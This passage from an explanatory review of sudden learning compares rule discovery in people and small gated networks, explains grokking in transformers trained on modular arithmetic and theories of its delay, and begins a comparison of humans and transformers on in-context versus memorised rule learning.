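| Switched suddenly | 39 | 10 |
| Did not switch suddenly | 18 | 32 |

The two measures agree for 71 people (72%) and have a correlation of 0.44. Unrelated measures with the same totals would agree for about 50%. A cruder measure, whether a person got more than 75% of the hard trials right, correlates better with the reports, at 0.67, probably because some people came to use colour without improving steeply enough to pass the threshold. The 18 people in the lower left of the table may have learned gradually, or improved too little for a steep slope. Some may also have said yes because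 the question mentioned colour.

Of the 49 people who switched suddenly, the ten who said they had not used colour are harder to explain. A few may have passed the threshold by luck, and others may have relied on colour without realising it.

### The network

The network has two inputs, one for motion and one for colour, and a single output. A positive output means one key and a negative output the other. Each input reaches the output through a weight and a gate, which multiply it:

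output = (g_m × w_m × x_m) + (g_c × w_c × x_c) + noise

Here x is an input, w its weight and g its gate, and the letters m and c stand for motion and colour. If the colour gate is zero, colour has no effect on the answer, however large its weight is. All four adjustable numbers start at 0.01.

The colour input is close to +0.22 or −0.22, depending on the colour. The size of the motion input depends on the difficulty of the trial. Löwe and colleagues chose the motion input sizes separately for each network, so that its accuracy at each difficulty level roughly matched that of a human counterpart before colour became useful.

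The correct answer y is +1 or −1, and training reduces this loss:

loss = ½ × (output − y)² + λ × (|g_m| + |g_c|)

The first part measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The second is a form of regularisation called an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each gate and does not apply to the weights. Its strength, λ, is 0.07. Gradient descent on this loss changes the colour weight and gate after each trial as follows, with a learning rate η of 0.6:

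change in w_c = η × x_c × g_c × error + noise

change in g_c = η × (x_c × w_c × error − λ × sign of g_c) + noise

The error is y minus the output. The rules for motion are the same, with the letters changed. The noise is a new random number each time, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. These rules stay the same throughout training, and the network has no separate mechanism for detecting a new rule or changing strategy.

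### When the colour gate can open

The rule for the gate contains two opposing forces. The penalty always pulls the gate towards zero by the same amount, λ. The other force, x_c × w_c × error, pushes it away from zero if colour helps to predict the answer. Setting noise aside, the gate can grow only if

x_c × w_c × error > λ

At first the output is close to zero on a hard trial, so the error is about 1. With a colour input of 0.22 and a penalty of 0.07, the weight must exceed 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. When the correct answer is −1, the colour input and the error both change sign, so their product stays the same.

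If a network's colour weight is 0.2, the push on its gate is 0.22 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.044. This is less than the penalty of 0.07, so the gate stays shut even though colour now predicts every answer. If the weight is 0.6, the push is 0.132 and the gate grows by 0.6 × (0.132 − 0.07) ≈ 0.037 in one trial. A negative weight works just as well because the gate then grows in the negative direction, making their product positive.

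Once the gate opens, growth speeds up, because the weight changes in proportion to the gate and the gate's change depends on the weight. Without the penalty and the noise, and with the error held at 1, each grows on every trial by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 times the other. Their sum then doubles about every six trials until colour supplies much of the answer and the error shrinks. A learning rule that makes small adjustments can therefore produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

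The noise determines whether the colour weight gets large enough. While the gate is nearly shut, training hardly affects this weight and no penalty pulls it back, so it drifts at random. Some networks have a large colour weight by the time colour becomes useful, some develop one later, and some never do within the experiment. This would explain why only some networks switch, and why they switch at different times.

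Löwe and colleagues' own tests support much of this account. Without noise in the updates, no network switched, as expected if the weight never leaves its starting value of 0.01. More noise led to more switches. Adding noise to only the colour weight and gate was enough to produce switches, while adding it to only the motion weight and gate had almost no effect. Noise added only to the gates had to be larger than noise added only to the weights to produce the same number of switches, presumably because the penalty keeps pulling the gates back. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later, which also fits the account, because doubling λ doubles the weight a network needs.

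The number of networks that switched at each noise level is puzzling, though. According to Löwe and colleagues, all the networks switched once the noise exceeded about 0.05, but fewer than half switched at 0.05, the level used in the main simulations.

The figure of 0.32 is also too low for most trials. On easier trials the motion input already supplies part of the answer, so the error is less than 1 and the colour weight must be larger. If the average error is 0.6, for example, the weight must exceed 0.53.

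This account also does not explain the full delay. At the start of the second phase, the networks that later switched had an average colour weight of 1.2. With that weight and an error of 0.6, a gate should grow by about 0.05 per trial and reach 0.2, the average gate size around the time of the switch, within about four trials. The actual delay averaged 175 trials. So the condition helps to explain why a gate stays shut and why it opens quickly, but something else in the simulations, or a wide spread around these averages, must explain much of the delay.

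### Silent knowledge

Löwe and colleagues examined the networks' gates and weights at the first trial on which colour was useful. The colour gates were close to zero in every network, so colour had no visible effect on behaviour. But the colour weights already differed, with an average absolute value of 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the others. Motion weights were about the same in both groups.

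The difference affected learning almost immediately. On the last trial before colour became useful, the gradient that drives change in the colour gate averaged zero in the networks that would later switch. Four trials into the new phase, it averaged 0.06. Over the first five trials, it averaged 0.05 in these networks and 0.01 in the others. Accuracy on hard trials in the networks that switched did not jump until much later. Because the network is so small, the researchers could see exactly where this hidden progress took place.

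To test whether the weights mattered, Löwe and colleagues trained 99 new networks and, just before colour became useful, set their weights to the average values found in networks that later switched. They did not change the gates. The share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. A large colour weight therefore makes a switch more likely but does not guarantee one.

They call what the weights hold "silent knowledge", but this name is misleading before the cue. Colour was random then, so there was nothing to know about it. A large weight could not record which colour went with which key, since positive and negative weights work equally well. It is closer to a lucky starting position that speeds up learning once colour becomes useful, and only the changes after that point are learning about colour.

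How the luck builds up is less clear. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, added on each of the 800 trials before the cue, should on average move a weight about 1.1 away from zero. The average across all 99 networks was about 0.8, roughly in line with this. However, Löwe and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in the total noise added to their weights and gates, and concluded that momentary fluctuations matter more than accumulated ones. If the noise was summed with its signs, the comparison could have missed an effect of accumulated noise, because networks that had drifted far in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

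Before the cue, an observer could have used the size of the colour weight to make a fair guess about which networks would switch. If the weights in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off of about 0.67 would sort roughly four in five networks correctly. But the observer would need to know that colour was about to matter. In a network with thousands of inputs, many irrelevant weights would be large by chance.

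### Other penalties and a larger network

When Löwe and colleagues removed the penalty, nearly all the networks started to use colour, and they did so sooner. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the square of the gate and works much like the weight decay used in modular addition, had a similar effect. Networks with an L2 penalty still improved abruptly, but their delays did not vary as widely, and they did not split into those that switched and those that did not.

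This follows from the update rule, in which an L2 penalty pulls the gate back by λ × g_c. That pull is almost zero when the gate is almost shut, so even a small weight can start to open it. The L1 penalty pulls with full strength however small the gate is, which creates the threshold. Multiplying the weight and gate is therefore enough to produce an abrupt rise, while the L1 penalty makes the rise late in some networks and absent in others. Networks without the L1 penalty also did better at the task.

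With its multiplicative gates, the network is mathematically equivalent to a simple two-layer network in which each input has its own path to the output and the penalty applies to the second layer. In 2014, Andrew Saxe, who also worked on this study, and colleagues showed that gradient descent can produce plateaus and sudden transitions in networks with several layers, even if each layer only multiplies and adds.

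Löwe and colleagues also trained a network with a hidden layer of 48 units between its inputs and outputs, a gate on every connection from the inputs and an L1 penalty on the gates. Of 99 such networks, 18 (18.2%) switched suddenly, and their delays again varied widely. The effect is therefore not confined to a network with four adjustable numbers. The lower share may not be due to the network's size, because this version also had a different loss, learning rate and penalty strength.

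### Do people learn this way?

The small network learns only by gradient descent and a little noise, yet its sudden switches pass the same kind of test as the human ones. This makes it hard to defend, as a general claim, Smith and Ell's argument that models based on gradual adjustment cannot reproduce sudden rule learning in people. Psychologists therefore can't conclude from an abrupt jump in accuracy alone that a person has a special mechanism for insight.

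Smith and Ell's more specific result still stands, because their models failed on tasks that required finding a cut-off, and the colour cue has only two values. The small network also receives motion and colour as separate inputs, whereas a person has to pick out colour from everything else that might matter, including the timing of the trials and the order of earlier answers.

The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of networks that switch can range from none to all depending on the noise, and falls as the penalty gets stronger. Löwe and colleagues call their choice of penalty strength arbitrary, and they chose the learning rate to match the average speed of learning. A model with this much freedom can match one percentage without working like a person. It is more impressive that a single setting produced sudden rises, varied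 delays and a mixture of switchers and non-switchers.

The model also does not predict which people will switch. A network whose human counterpart switched was no more likely to switch than any other, so the model matches people only as a group.

People and networks also trained differently before the cue. People had 200 practice trials, half of them with all the dots moving together, followed by 200 at all levels of difficulty. Networks had 600 practice trials, none with all the dots moving together, followed by the same 200. On the account above, more training gives the colour weight more time to wander. The typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of its length, so the weight would wander about 1.4 times as far in 800 trials as in 400. Fewer networks might have switched if they had trained only as much as people did.

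Before colour became useful, networks that later switched were less accurate on hard trials than the others, at 58% against 64%. This surprised Löwe and colleagues, who found no significant difference in people. But the human difference, 59% against 62%, was in the same direction and fairly close to significance (p = 0.07), so people and networks may not differ in this respect. The condition for opening the gate suggests a reason for the pattern in networks. If a network gets less of the answer from motion, more error remains, so a smaller colour weight is enough to open the gate. A larger experiment could test whether people who get less out of the first method are also more likely to discover the second.

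### Insight after a nap

If the explanation applies to people, something in the brain should act like the penalty. One candidate is the weakening of connections between neurons that some researchers believe happens during sleep. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) used the dot task to study whether a nap helps people discover the colour rule.

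Ninety people did the task with a 20-minute break in a dark room, reclining in an armchair with a plastic cup in one hand. The cup was likely to fall and wake them as they entered deeper sleep. Colour became useful 50 trials before the break, and the researchers left out 15 people who found the rule before it. Seven others had unusable brain recordings. Of the remaining 68, the following numbers discovered the rule after the break:

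| State reached during the break | Discovered the rule |
|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1, the lightest stage of sleep | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2, the next stage | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The researchers had predicted that N1 would help, as it had in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021), by Célia Lacaux and colleagues. That study gave people number problems with a hidden shortcut. After a break, 83% of those who had reached only N1 found it, compared with 31% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached N2. The dot task did not reproduce the benefit of N1, and N2 seemed to help instead. The difference between N2 and staying awake was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the researchers had not set out to test it, and the difference between N2 and N1 was not significant. They also did not randomly assign people to sleep or stay awake, so people who fall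 asleep easily may differ in other ways.

Löwe and colleagues also compared the 71% who discovered the rule after the break with the 49% who had switched in the 2024 experiment, which had no break. The comparison is shaky because the criterion for insight had changed. In the nap study, people counted as having an insight if they got more than 85% of the hardest trials right in the last block before the researchers explained the rule, whether or not they had improved suddenly.

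The link to regularisation comes from a further analysis of the brain recordings. Electrical activity in the brain is generally weaker at higher frequencies, and the steepness of this decline is called the spectral slope. The slope gets steeper as sleep deepens. People with a steeper slope during the break were more likely to discover the rule, and the slope predicted discovery better than sleep stage did. Other work has linked the slope to the balance between excitation and inhibition in the brain, so Löwe and colleagues speculate that it may reflect something like regularisation.

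That reading is hard to reconcile with the small network, in which a stronger penalty made switches rarer. The researchers suggest that sleep might instead weaken what people had learned before the nap and let them start again. In the network, weakening the motion connection would leave more error for colour to correct, which should make a switch easier, but weakening the colour connection as well would make a switch harder. The researchers add that it is still unclear whether connections weaken during this kind of sleep.

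## Grokking: a network that memorises addition and generalises much later

In grokking, a network gets much better at unseen items long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training items. The dot network, by contrast, was still making mistakes on hard trials when it switched to colour.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small transformers that learned to fill in tables of calculations. The table for addition modulo 97 has a row and a column for each number from 0 to 96, which makes 9,409 sums. The researchers trained a network on a random share of the table and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so it could learn that 8 comes after 7, or any other relation between the numbers, only from the answers.

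Their best-known example uses division modulo 97, where x / y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For a network that is given only symbols, this is the same task as subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers renamed. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of its training items right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised in the first 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect on unseen items.

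The delay was therefore hundreds of times as long as the memorisation. But the rise in accuracy itself may have lasted several hundred thousand steps, so the curve probably looks abrupt largely because its time axis is logarithmic. The loss on unseen items rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it began to fall, so someone watching it would have thought the network was getting worse.

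The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, in which the network combined rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of the table used for training. Between 25% and 30%, each one-point reduction raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. The time to memorise hardly changed. With larger shares, accuracy on training and unseen items rose almost together. On another task, using the formula x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

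Most later work uses addition. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, calls it "essentially the fruit fly of grokking".

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used all the training sums, so one step was one epoch. The network memorised early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

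The network had learned to place the numbers around circles and to add by rotating. On a clock numbered 0 to 6, for example, 5 + 4 makes 9, which wraps around to 2. If the numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is 360° / 7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network never handles the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them by a standard formula:

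cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 5 + 4 this gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and A + B. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but its neighbours on the circle also score well. Using a second circle, on which each step covers twice the angle, helps to separate them:

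| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score on the second circle | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers, one step on the simplest circle is only 3.2°, so a wrong answer one step away would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, on which one step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours each score about −2. The method works for any pair of numbers, so the network could answer sums it had never seen.

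Power and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in a network trained on addition. They found that the output weights for the different numbers formed a ring, which they could trace by repeatedly adding 8.

To check that the network relied on these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation. When they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five circles, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harming performance. When they instead removed the ten directions in the network's internal activity that carry the circles' cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would score by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

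### What changes while test accuracy is flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's solution, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five circles contribute to its output, so it falls as the circles become useful. Excluded loss is the loss on the training items when everything except the circles contributes. It is low if the network has memorised the answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circles rather than memorisation.

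| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Stays low | Stays low |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, both ordinary losses stayed flat while the network shifted from producing its training answers from memory to computing them with the circles. Most of this hidden progress happened before the score on unseen items improved, because the memorising parts still interfered with the circles' answers by producing wrong outputs for unseen sums. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the memorising parts and the test loss dropped. Consistent with this account, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply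 during cleanup.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual inside the network, but their measures are not entirely smooth. The restricted loss bends when grokking begins, and a measure of how few frequencies the network uses increases sharply during cleanup. The rise in performance was not very abrupt. If it lasted the whole cleanup phase, it took 4,600 epochs, about 40% as long as the delay.

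The two measures also depend on hindsight, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internals, describes this as the usual way to build a progress measure. Even with these measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Later attempts to forecast grokking use other signals.

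### Why the network generalises so late

After the network memorises the training items, its training loss is close to zero, so errors on those items now change its weights very little. Explanations of the delay before it generalises differ on what drives the later changes.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers one explanation. It compares a circuit that memorises with one that computes the general rule, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation. A circuit is more efficient if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs more weight with every added item, while the general circuit needs the same amount however many items there are. Suppose memorising needs one unit of squared weight per sum and the general circuit, the circle solution, needs 1,000 units in total. Memorising is then more efficient below 1,000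 training sums and the circle solution above that. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, and weight decay then slowly moves it to the more efficient solution.

On this account, the two circuits are equally efficient at a critical amount of data. Near that amount, the general circuit has only a slight advantage, which would explain why Power and colleagues found such long delays before generalisation when they trained on a small share of the data. The account also led to two predictions that nobody had tested. A network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on less than the critical amount, an effect known as ungrokking. Near the critical amount, a network should generalise late and only partly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, experiments confirmed both predictions. These results support the account better than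 a fit to known curves would, because few people would have expected a network to forget a rule it had learned while its training items still obeyed that rule.

But weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Although Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked addition without some form of regularisation, Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay. Vimal Thilak and colleagues have proposed that instabilities in training can have the same effect as regularisation.

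The other main explanation concerns features, the quantities a network computes from its input on the way to an answer. These are essentially random at the start of training. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a grokking network first fits its training items with these features almost unchanged, much as ordinary regression finds the best combination of fixed inputs. This fit fails on unseen items because random features have little to do with the rule. The features change to suit the task only later.

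Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for delayed generalisation. The network's initial features must be poorly suited to the task, and the network must initially be able to fit the training data without changing those features. There must also be enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

If this is right, starting the network in a different state should remove the delay. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as making the initial weights smaller, scaling down the network's output or scaling up the targets. All of them make it harder to fit the data without changing the features, and they eliminated the delay in the experiments the paper draws on. The paper concludes that grokking is a special case of what happens when the starting point is badly chosen.

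The two explanations are compatible, because the first concerns which solution the network ends up with and the second concerns why it starts with the wrong one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines elements of both. In its analysis, the network quickly finds weights that fit the training data, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights that fit it equally well. The paper notes that without weight decay the change tends to come much later and be less sharp, which matches the division network's late, drawn-out rise.

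Experimenters can also end the delay before generalisation when they choose. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, trained transformers on a fifth of an addition table at a learning rate too low for grokking. After up to several hundred thousand steps, they raised the learning rate to 0.01. The features began to change quickly and the network generalised. Raising it only to 0.001 changed the features too little for the network to generalise. A long plateau can therefore end because someone changed a training setting, without a slow build-up that an observer could have tracked.

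### Setting the delay by controlling the weights

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues measured how the delay depends on the weight norm, which is the overall size of a network's weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59. The norm rose sharply while a network memorised, peaked around step 340 and then fell under weight decay. Networks generalised when the norm reached about 55, whether they had trained on 30% or 65% of the table.

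This looked like a threshold, so Truong and colleagues tested whether a network could generalise without crossing it. From a point after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a fixed multiple, ρ, of 54.6, the level at which an undisturbed network generalised. They repeated each condition from 16 random starts. The table shows the median number of steps until accuracy on unseen sums reached 90%:

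| Norm held at | ρ | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at every norm, so 54.6 is not a threshold. It is simply where the norm happens to be when an undisturbed network generalises. But a higher norm made the wait much longer, according to this law:

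time to generalise ∝ e^(α × ρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Under this law, raising ρ by 0.15 should multiply the time by e^1.125, or about 3.1. At the lower learning rate, the measured factors were 2.7 for the first such increase and 3.3 for the second, but only 2.1 for the third, so the law overestimates the delay at high norms. In a finer series of tests, the law held for ρ up to 1.25. The same α fitted tables for the moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71, with ρ measured against each table's critical norm. A small attention network followed a law of the same form with an α of about 15, and its median time rose from 718 steps at a ρ of 0.85 to 73,966 at 1.15.

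At the lower learning rate, none of the networks held at a ρ of 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped training at 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. A curve that is still flat when training stops is therefore weak evidence that the network would never have learned the rule.

The researchers set the norm themselves, and holding it at its natural value caused no delay, which is good evidence that the norm affects when these networks generalise. Rescaling the norm once had little effect, because it soon returned to its usual course. The law is a fit to measurements, and nobody has yet derived the value of α from theory.

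Lyle and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the wait depends on the learning rate relative to the weight norm. A large norm makes each update a smaller fraction of the weights, so the features change more slowly. In their experiments, networks whose norm stayed roughly constant generalised quickly if the learning rate was high enough. The table above suggests that this ratio is part of the answer, since raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. But if only the ratio mattered, the eightfold increase would have more than offset raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0, and the wait would have fallen below 1,492 steps instead of being 16,893.

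Truong and colleagues also claim that no setting of weight decay could produce the slow, high-norm states in their experiment, but their own results cast doubt on this. They compared only settings of 1 and above, yet they report elsewhere that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as in the third row of the table. Weak weight decay may be the usual way to produce a high norm and a long delay before generalisation.

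A related theory covers networks whose norm is free to fall. According to Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay is, up to a constant factor,

1 / (learning rate × weight decay) × log(squared norm after memorisation / squared norm after grokking)

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, so the time they take to shrink from one size to another grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay between memorisation and generalisation. The theory agreed well with 293 training runs, although its estimates of individual delays, made at the time of memorisation, were off by 35% on average.

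Neither law applies directly to large language models. Most transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, so the size of many weights no longer affects the output. When Truong and colleagues added it to their attention network, no single norm controlled the delay.

The delay before generalisation can also vary greatly by chance. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained five networks on addition modulo 97 with identical settings but different random starts. The delay was 20,000, 26,000 and 32,000 steps in three networks and 210,000 in a fourth, while the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps. All five had memorised their training items by step 2,000, so the training curves did not show which networks would take longer to generalise.

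After memorising its training sums but before generalising, one of these networks scored about 20% on unseen sums. Guessing among the 97 possible answers would give about 1%, although Manir and Rupa describe the network's score as near chance. The network probably did better than guessing because it begins by adding together its representations of the two numbers, so it always gives a + b and b + a the same answer. Once it has memorised a fifth of the table, it also gets about a fifth of the unseen sums right, because the training set included those sums with the numbers swapped. A score well above chance therefore doesn't always mean that a network has begun to learn the rule.

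### Is grokking a phase transition?

The best evidence that grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense comes from Bi and colleagues, who found that the change in their networks' internal activity became sharper around a common training share as the addition table grew. They found similar boundaries for subtraction and multiplication, at somewhat larger shares. These boundaries fit the efficiency explanation, which predicts a critical amount of data.

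The evidence from repeated runs is mixed on whether the transition is discontinuous, like freezing. If it is, runs near the boundary should fall into two clusters, one with diffuse activity and one with concentrated activity. For the two largest primes, a statistic describing the spread of the runs turned negative, which points to a discontinuous change. However, the 50 runs in each condition formed a single cluster.

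The boundary, at around 40% of the table, is also specific to one network and one way of training it. Nanda and colleagues' network generalised with 30% of the table, and those of Manir and Rupa and of Lyle and colleagues generalised with 20%. Some of Bi and colleagues' networks below the boundary might have generalised if they had trained for longer than 40,000 steps. That limit may also affect the comparison between table sizes, because every step used 512 sums. A network training on 40% of the table could go through its data more than 10,000 times for modulus 53, but only about 300 times for modulus 397. Training on every table for the same number of passes would show whether the sharpening comes from the size of the task alone.

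*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* makes a weaker case. Its main experiment uses a task with only four possible items, and the network trains on all of them, so the jump in accuracy cannot be late generalisation to unseen items. The paper presents this design as a way to isolate what happens to the training updates, and refers to a companion study for evidence from modular addition. But it measures size by the number of weights, a measure that Bi and colleagues reject.

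Other theories do not require a sharp transition. One compares grokking to glass, which settles extremely slowly towards a stable state. The results on weight norm fit a gradual process better than a threshold, since the delay grew smoothly as the norm increased. Bi and colleagues' evidence concerns the amount of data, not progress over training time.

### How often grokking happens outside such experiments

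Jeffares and van der Schaar object that grokking has little to do with practical machine learning. It appears mostly with small tables of calculations and fades as the training set grows. They report that attempts to observe it in realistic settings failed, and they do not consider it a practical concern in training the most advanced models.

One reply is that grokking can occur with other kinds of data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it in calculation tasks. They explain grokking by how loss depends on the weight norm. Training loss is low at any norm above a certain level, while test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network that starts with a large norm can fit its training items long before it generalises. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that Liu and colleagues had to make the initial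 weights far larger than anyone normally would. The mechanism is therefore not specific to arithmetic, but it does not arise in ordinary training.

Truong and colleagues cite work by Golechha, who found grokking without such preparation on handwritten digits and film reviews, in some cases with no weight decay and while the weight norm was rising. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it outside neural networks, in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They also induced it in calculation tasks by adding irrelevant inputs. They suggest that it may be possible in any model whose search for a solution weighs errors against complexity, though that would not make it more common in practice.

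In pretraining, language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network went through the same 3,830 sums about 10,000 times before it generalised. A language model therefore has less opportunity to memorise its whole training set and generalise much later. Particular abilities may still appear late. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention work in which performance on unusual kinds of data, or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, kept improving after the ordinary test score had levelled off.

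Sudden improvement doesn't require memorisation. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply after some epochs. Gopalani and Hu's transformers saw new items at every step, and their loss also plateaued and then dropped suddenly. Sudden improvement of this kind matters more than grokking in the narrow sense to someone monitoring a large model, because it can occur without repeated data.

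Lyle and colleagues give another reason to study grokking: slow change in features also causes problems in more ordinary tasks. An image classifier trained first on a small part of its data and then on all of it often ends up less accurate than one trained on all the data from the start. They closed this gap with the same method that triggered grokking on the addition task, raising the learning rate when the new data arrived while keeping the weight norm from growing.

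### How grokking differs from human insight

A network that is about to grok already answers all its training items correctly, unlike people just before the "aha!" moments to which grokking is often compared. In the experiments with striped patches and rectangles, people were close to chance beforehand on the items they were learning from. In the dot task, they had a method that worked on most trials, but they still got more than a third of the hard trials wrong just before they switched to colour.

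In the hidden-rule experiments of Trabasso and Bower, people used their errors to rule out candidate rules. A network that has memorised its training items makes no errors on them, so its later generalisation must come from regularisation or slow drift in the weights. The penalty in the small dot network held the colour gate shut and made switches rarer, whereas weight decay in the addition task usually makes generalisation happen sooner, unless it is so strong that the network cannot learn at all.

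Some of the difference comes from how researchers measure performance. Grokking is a gap between two curves, one for training items and one for unseen items. Most experiments with people produce only one curve, because each trial is both a test and training. When a person sorts a new patch, their answer shows what they have learned so far, and the feedback then teaches them something. In this respect, people are more like a network that sees new items at every step than one that goes through the same sums thousands of times.

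A closer human parallel would be a child who has learned a third of an addition table by heart, recites it without mistakes for weeks and then finds that they can work out the rest. To look for this, an experimenter would have to keep people practising a fixed set of items after they had mastered it, and repeatedly test them on new items without feedback. The rocket-ship experiment could not have detected it, because people practised on all eight ships, leaving no new ones for a test.

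## People and transformers trained on the same kinds of rule task

To tell whether a learner has memorised answers or found a rule, researchers need a task in which both strategies work during training but only one works afterwards. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave versions of such a task to 530 people and to small transformers. The amount of repetition in training largely determined which strategy a learner adopted, and its effect was similar in people and transformers.

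On each trial, a person saw a central image surrounded by a ring of seven images alternating with seven digits. The ring always included a copy of the central image, and the correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from that copy. If the central image was a cat and part of the ring read "cat, 8, dog, 1" clockwise, the answer was 1. The researchers told people that a rule existed but not what it was, and showed them the correct digit after each answer. The correct digit for each image stayed the same throughout training, so a person could also succeed by remembering that the cat goes with 1.

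### Three tests and four mixes of training items

After 150 training trials, people took three tests of 30 trials each, without feedback. The first used new images, so only the rule could give the right answer. The second showed a familiar image in the centre but left it out of the ring, so people had to answer from memory. In the third, the familiar image was in the ring, but the rule gave a different digit from the one in training. This test had no correct answer and showed whether a person preferred the rule or memory when the two gave different answers.

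Machine-learning researchers call the rule-based strategy in-context learning, because the network takes the answer from its input sequence without changing its weights. They call the memory-based strategy in-weights learning.

To set the amount of repetition, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield ranked the images and made the probability of showing the image with rank k proportional to 1/k^α. Four groups of about 30 people trained with different values of α:

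| α | How often the commonest central images appeared in 150 trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | Every image once |
| 1 | 25, 13, 9, 7, then many rarer images |
| 2 | 92, 23, 11, 6, then a few rarer images |
| 4 | 139, 9, 2 |

The tests gave opposite results for the two extreme groups. Guessing among the ten digits would give 10%.

| | Varied training (α = 0) | Repetitive training (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on new images | 85.7% | 17.0% |
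| Correct on the memory test | 7.3% | 97.4% |

In the third test, people again followed the rule after varied training and relied more on memory as training became more repetitive. The researchers found the same effects in a second experiment with 120 new people, using an analysis they had fixed in advance.

Part of the difference in memory scores comes from the design of the test, which drew its images with the same frequencies as training. About 93% of the questions for the most repetitive group concerned a single image, while the varied group had to recall the digits of images they had seen once. But the rule also worked on every trial in the repetitive group, and most people in that group still did not learn it.

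### The same training score from different strategies

Accuracy at the end of training averaged 85.6%, and the mix of images had no detectable effect on it. Someone who had memorised a few answers could therefore get the same score as someone who had found the rule. With α = 4, a person who knew the digit for the most common image and got everything else wrong would score 93%.

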